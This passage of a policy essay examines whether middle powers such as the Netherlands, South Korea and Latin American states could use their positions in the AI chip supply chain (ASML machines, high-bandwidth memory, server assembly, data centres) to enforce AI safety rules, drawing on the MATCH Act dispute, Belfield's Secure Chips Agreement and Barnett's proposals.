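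So far the United States has imposed most of the restrictions, and they have targeted China. In October 2022 it barred exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, along with American support for Chinese production. Japan and the Netherlands later tightened their own controls on chipmaking equipment. Under American pressure, the Netherlands had already been refusing since 2019 to license exports of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China.

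The United States has also made exceptions for its own companies. In 2025 it required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision. That December President Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a share of the revenue. Allies that had given up sales to support a common policy had reason to consider this unfair.

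The latest dispute is over the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress. It would cover immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type below EUV, and support for machines already in China. Allies would get 150 days to align their own controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026).

In November 2026 the Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act, a US bill to curb ASML's exports, citing sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might lose all its business in China (Quell, *Trade minister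 hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Parliament backed ASML, and a vote in Congress was approaching (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act*, 2026).

Dutch resistance to the MATCH Act is poor evidence that the Netherlands would give up sales of chip machines for a safety embargo. The Dutch are openly defying Washington, a close ally, which may encourage people who want middle powers to use their chokepoints, but they are doing it to defend their freedom to sell. An embargo would require them to give up sales, most of them to friendly countries.

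### Customers and protectors

A supplier and its buyers can depend equally on each other. North American customers provide about three quarters of TSMC's revenue, and American chip designers buy most of South Korea's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Taiwan also relies on American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, and Germany and the Netherlands belong to NATO.

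South Korea is also exposed because Samsung and SK hynix run large memory factories in China that need American equipment. In 2025 the US Commerce Department withdrew the companies' standing permission to import this equipment, then switched them to one-year approvals. Washington could therefore damage both companies by letting the approvals lapse.

China can retaliate too. In 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which some chips require. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. European carmakers warned that they would run short of basic chips, and the Dutch government suspended its takeover order within about seven weeks. Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, so the dispute suggests that a country can be strong at the most advanced stage of the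 chip supply chain and still be vulnerable at an ordinary one.

Brookings expects Washington to respond to even a moderate plan for middle-power independence. The US government could put licence conditions on advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security ties, or impose tariffs on national security grounds. Brookings therefore advises middle powers not to use their supply positions to apply pressure, and hopes that mutual dependence will restrain all sides.

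This is sensible advice for a country that mainly wants to avoid another cut-off like the one in June 2026, because a government may hesitate to stop supplying AI models to a country that supplies its memory chips. But this kind of leverage only protects what a country already has. To impose a safety rule on others, a coalition would have to credibly threaten an embargo, and Brookings' coalition would have promised not to make that threat.

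### A memory embargo with and without South Korea

Stopping any one stage of the supply chain would stop production of AI chips, so a coalition would need nearly all the suppliers of one stage rather than every supplier in the chain. In memory, for example, a coalition could not stop production if the most important supplier refused to join.

In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026). These shares add up to 101% because of rounding, so the two South Korean companies together had about 82%. Although Micron is American, it makes much of its memory in Japan and Taiwan, whose governments could in principle block exports.

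Suppose the world makes 100 units of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) per quarter. American frontier developers and their suppliers want 80 units, and everyone else wants 20. A coalition that includes Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan halts HBM exports until the developers accept outside testing. The table assumes that Japan and Taiwan could stop all of Micron's output.

| Coalition | Units withheld | Units still on sale | Units the developers can buy, out of 80 |
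|---|---|---|---|
| With South Korea, Micron keeps selling | 82 | 18 | 18 at most |
| With South Korea, Japan and Taiwan stop Micron | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Without South Korea, Micron keeps selling | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Without South Korea, Japan and Taiwan stop Micron | 18 | 82 | 80 |

If South Korea joins, the coalition cuts the developers' supply by more than three quarters even if Micron keeps selling, but otherwise the embargo has almost no effect on them. In the last row, the developers can outbid other buyers, who would get 2 units instead of 20. The embargo would then mostly hurt universities and smaller companies, including some in the coalition's own countries.

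*삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein, based on export statistics, that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion in HBM revenue against $7.6 billion. Seoul's position would be much the same whichever company led. On these figures, joining would put about $16 billion in South Korean sales at risk every quarter, not counting any American retaliation.

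The embargo would also weaken over time. HBM is stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, so Micron could move more of its DRAM production to HBM. Micron earned almost $40 billion from DRAM in the third quarter, 20.6% of all DRAM revenue, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). That is more than twice Bernstein's estimate for Korean HBM, though high memory prices make revenue a poor guide to capacity. But the change would be slow, since even SK hynix had signal problems with its newest HBM in 2026 that delayed customers' approval.

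### Influence over price, place and training

South Korea's memory chip companies already profit from scarcity. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose by 24.5% in the third quarter, to over $192 billion, and North American cloud companies kept placing extra orders after negotiating multiyear contracts. The sellers had a great deal of power over price, but there is no sign that this gave them any influence over how their customers trained AI models.

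A government can also use its position to attract factories or data centres, as many do. But to affect what a developer trains, it must attach a condition to the sale and have a way to check compliance. That is difficult for the Netherlands. ASML sells machines to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia. Nvidia supplies server makers, which sell to cloud companies, which rent computing power to developers. Dutch officials would have to follow a chip through all of these companies to learn anything about a training run.

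A country that hosts a data centre can monitor training directly by sending inspectors and requiring the operator to report large training runs. But it has little power to stop a developer from leaving, because the developer can usually find another host. Although developers have no alternative to ASML, the governments with the strongest monopolies are the least able to observe training.

### What Latin America supplies

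Latin America's position is mostly of the second kind. Mexico comes closest to holding a place in the chip supply chain. In 2024 Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, announced a very large plant in Guadalajara to assemble Nvidia's AI servers, and Mexican factories have become a major source of servers for American data centres. A sudden halt in this production would delay many data centre projects.

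A Mexican restriction on server exports would probably not delay buyers for long. In April 2025, Nvidia said its partners would build AI supercomputers at new plants in Texas and expected mass production to increase within 12 to 15 months. Assembly depends on skilled workers, space and good logistics, which companies can find in several countries. Washington could also respond with tariffs on Mexican cars or food rather than servers.

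Costa Rica's experience shows that companies can move chip assembly and testing to other countries. Intel had assembled and tested chips there for most of the time since the late 1990s, but in July 2025 it announced that it would move these operations to larger sites in Vietnam and Malaysia. Costa Rica had done nothing to provoke the move, and its political ties to Washington did not prevent it.

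Brazil offers data centres a large grid that runs mostly on renewable power. In 2025, TikTok announced a project in the state of Ceará worth more than R$200 billion. Redata, a tax scheme the government introduced that year, asked companies to use clean energy and reserve at least 10% of their computing capacity for the domestic market. These conditions could help Brazilian companies get computing power, but they did not require anyone to report or test a model.

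**Chile** has shown that a host country can change how a company builds data centres. In 2024 an environmental court partly withdrew approval for a Google data centre in Santiago over concerns about water and climate change. Google said it would restart the approval process with an air-cooled design. The court influenced the data centre's location and design but did not limit which AI models Google could run there.

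**Argentina** is further from having leverage. The OpenAI project there began as a letter of intent with a local company, Sur Energy, for a data centre of up to 500 megawatts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes a projection that the largest training run of 2030 could need about 5 gigawatts, ten times as much. Even if built in full, the data centre would probably suit running models or smaller training runs better than the largest training runs. President Milei's preference for light regulation also makes safety conditions unlikely.

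Minerals give the region limited power over AI. Data centres use a lot of copper, but so do buildings, cars and power grids, and traders can resell Chilean copper to anyone. Lithium from Argentina and Chile goes mainly into batteries. Brazil produces about nine tenths of the world's niobium, most of which strengthens steel. Brazil also has some of the largest known reserves of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, but it mines little of them, and China does most of the world's refining. With better refining capacity, Brazil would have more influence over price, and perhaps over where companies build factories, but it still would not know who was training a dangerous model.

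### The Secure Chips Agreement

The best-developed proposal for using chip supply to enforce AI safety rules comes from Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge. It is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept international safeguards. A new International AI Agency would set standards for frontier training, monitor compliance, and help countries share the benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. A state that lost access could regain it by meeting the standards.

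Belfield suggests building this up in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies record its transfers in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. Auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips. One would estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answered a coded message, and another would prevent users from linking too many chips together.
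4. Members withhold chips from states that stay outside the agency's regime.

The registry would solve the problem of the distant Dutch official by following the chip from the factory to the data centre. It would also affect very little ordinary trade, since Belfield estimates that only about one in 400,000 chips is a most advanced AI chip. Stockpiling would not help a state for long because each generation of chips soon becomes outdated.

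The agreement would need active support from only five places: Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. All but the United States are middle powers. Any of the five could weaken the agreement by refusing to support it, and the United States designs the chips and hosts most of the companies the rules would cover. Belfield wrote the plan in September 2024, when Washington still supported the summits and had its own reporting rules for large training runs. The United States has since rejected global governance of AI. The other four suppliers could prepare a registry, but they could hardly run the agreement against American opposition.

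Belfield concedes that the agreement could encourage smuggling and increase tension with China. It could also seem unfair to states that want chips but have no approved rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Brazil would probably share that complaint. It stayed out of the nuclear treaty until 1998, largely because it thought the treaty unfairly allowed some countries to have the bomb but not others. Brazil might accept inspections in return for promised access to chips if it had a real say in setting the standards.

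### Keeping the supply chain narrow

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries that governments may one day want to halt AI development but no longer be able to. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways this could happen, from smuggled chips to companies with too much political influence, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse.

For hardware, Barnett recommends tracking existing chips and keeping the supply chain concentrated. Governments would export chipmaking equipment only to places likely to accept future inspections. They would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, and these buyers would instead rent computing power from large, visible data centres. Tracking new chips as they leave a few factories is much easier than finding old ones that have spread around the world.

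These measures would preserve the chokepoints, which suits the home governments of ASML and TSMC but not most other middle powers. A country that wants sovereign AI would be told to keep renting computing power from companies that Washington can order to cut it off. Barnett also considers a more multipolar world an obstacle to a halt, because it would be harder to start with an agreement between the United States and China and then have each side's allies join. Much of what middle powers want for their own security could therefore make a later halt more difficult.

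Building public supercomputers need not conflict much with a halt on dangerous training. Inspectors would need to know where the large clusters are, and a public supercomputer in Brazil would be easy to find. Governments could put such machines on a shared register from the start. Thousands of small private clusters would be a much greater problem.

### Whether cheaper training defeats compute limits

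Compute limits lose force as developers learn to do more with less. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The gap between those estimates matters a great deal. Take a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today:

| Yearly improvement | Time until 10²⁵ operations are enough | Time until 10²⁴ are enough |
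|---|---|---|
| 3 times | About 2 years | About 4 years |
| 60 times | About 7 months | About 13 months |

The last column is the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. At the faster rate, a model that only the largest companies could train this year would be legal for anyone to train early in the year after next. A regulator could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary companies under inspection. Barnett's plan therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient, which would be very hard to enforce. Belfield accepts that more efficient training, or better methods for training across scattered data centres, would greatly weaken the case for chip controls.

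Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a frontier model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of a few chips can run a copy. An embargo that begins after a company has trained a dangerous model may therefore come too late, especially if someone has stolen or published the model.

Chips still matter when training needs less computing power, because the companies with the most chips can use the same improvements to build more capable models. Cutting the supply of chips could still slow the leading companies and reduce the number of copies of their models they could run. It would be much less effective at preventing anyone from acquiring a capability that is already known. Middle powers therefore probably have the most leverage before a dangerous capability exists, which is also when it is hardest to persuade governments to use that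 leverage.

### The groups that chip suppliers have joined

Most of the states with chip suppliers already belong to the US-led Pax Silica. In November 2026 ten governments went further and signed its San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

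That list omits the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and every Latin American state, including El Salvador, which belongs to Pax Silica. The declaration creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It is meant to stop others from obtaining or misusing the technology. The working groups could one day discuss how to track chips, but countries are unlikely to use a group led by the United States to plan conditions on American developers.

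*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, September 2026) includes a case study simulating responses to the American chip controls of 2022. Language models played 13 governments, companies and other parties, each working from public records of what its real counterpart had done. The simulated parties formed 77 coalitions, and none crossed the line between the United States and China. At first glance, this seems to confirm that chip politics will stay divided into blocs.

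When Le and colleagues told the models to form coalitions across that line, 37 of 72 coalitions crossed it. The researchers therefore attribute the contrast to the instruction rather than to how states behave. Only one of the models' 370 moves changed a party's position.

Caution is also warranted because the models had probably read about the 2022 controls and their aftermath during training. The researchers' checks found that the models they could test already knew some later events. In a different case, simulated versions of Nvidia and Microsoft agreed on a deal with each other, whereas the real companies had made separate commitments to a government programme. Dividing the work among simulated parties also made predictions less accurate. Parties that worked alone scored 0.65 out of 1 at judging whom a policy would help or harm, and three rounds of discussion raised this to 0.70. A single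 model that considered everyone at once scored 0.77.

The simulation provides very little evidence about whether South Korea would join a safety embargo. Its parties were reacting to an American measure against China, and no minister had to face angry exporters or a threat to withdraw troops. The simulation could still help officials think of deals to propose to real negotiators.

### What usable leverage would look like

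If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the law will test whether a middle power can keep control of its own chokepoint under American pressure. The Netherlands will have done so if it still decides for itself which machines ASML may sell and service after the 150 days. If it gives way, it will be hard to believe that it could restrict supplies to American companies over AI safety.

A more direct test would be an export licence with a safety condition. South Korea might require buyers of high-bandwidth memory to ensure that anyone who used chips made with it for a very large training run reported the run to an international registry. Nvidia would have to pass the condition on to its customers. If an American developer filed a report that its own government did not require, and South Korea kept the condition after the United States objected, that would be strong evidence that a supplier can influence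 training. A delayed or altered training run would be stronger evidence.

Latin American governments could try something similar with less at stake. Brazil could offer tax relief only to data centres that report training runs above a set size and admit inspectors. If the first operator to accept only ran existing models, that would be little evidence of leverage. Stronger evidence would be a developer reporting a large training run in advance and carrying it out in Brazil despite offers from countries without these conditions.
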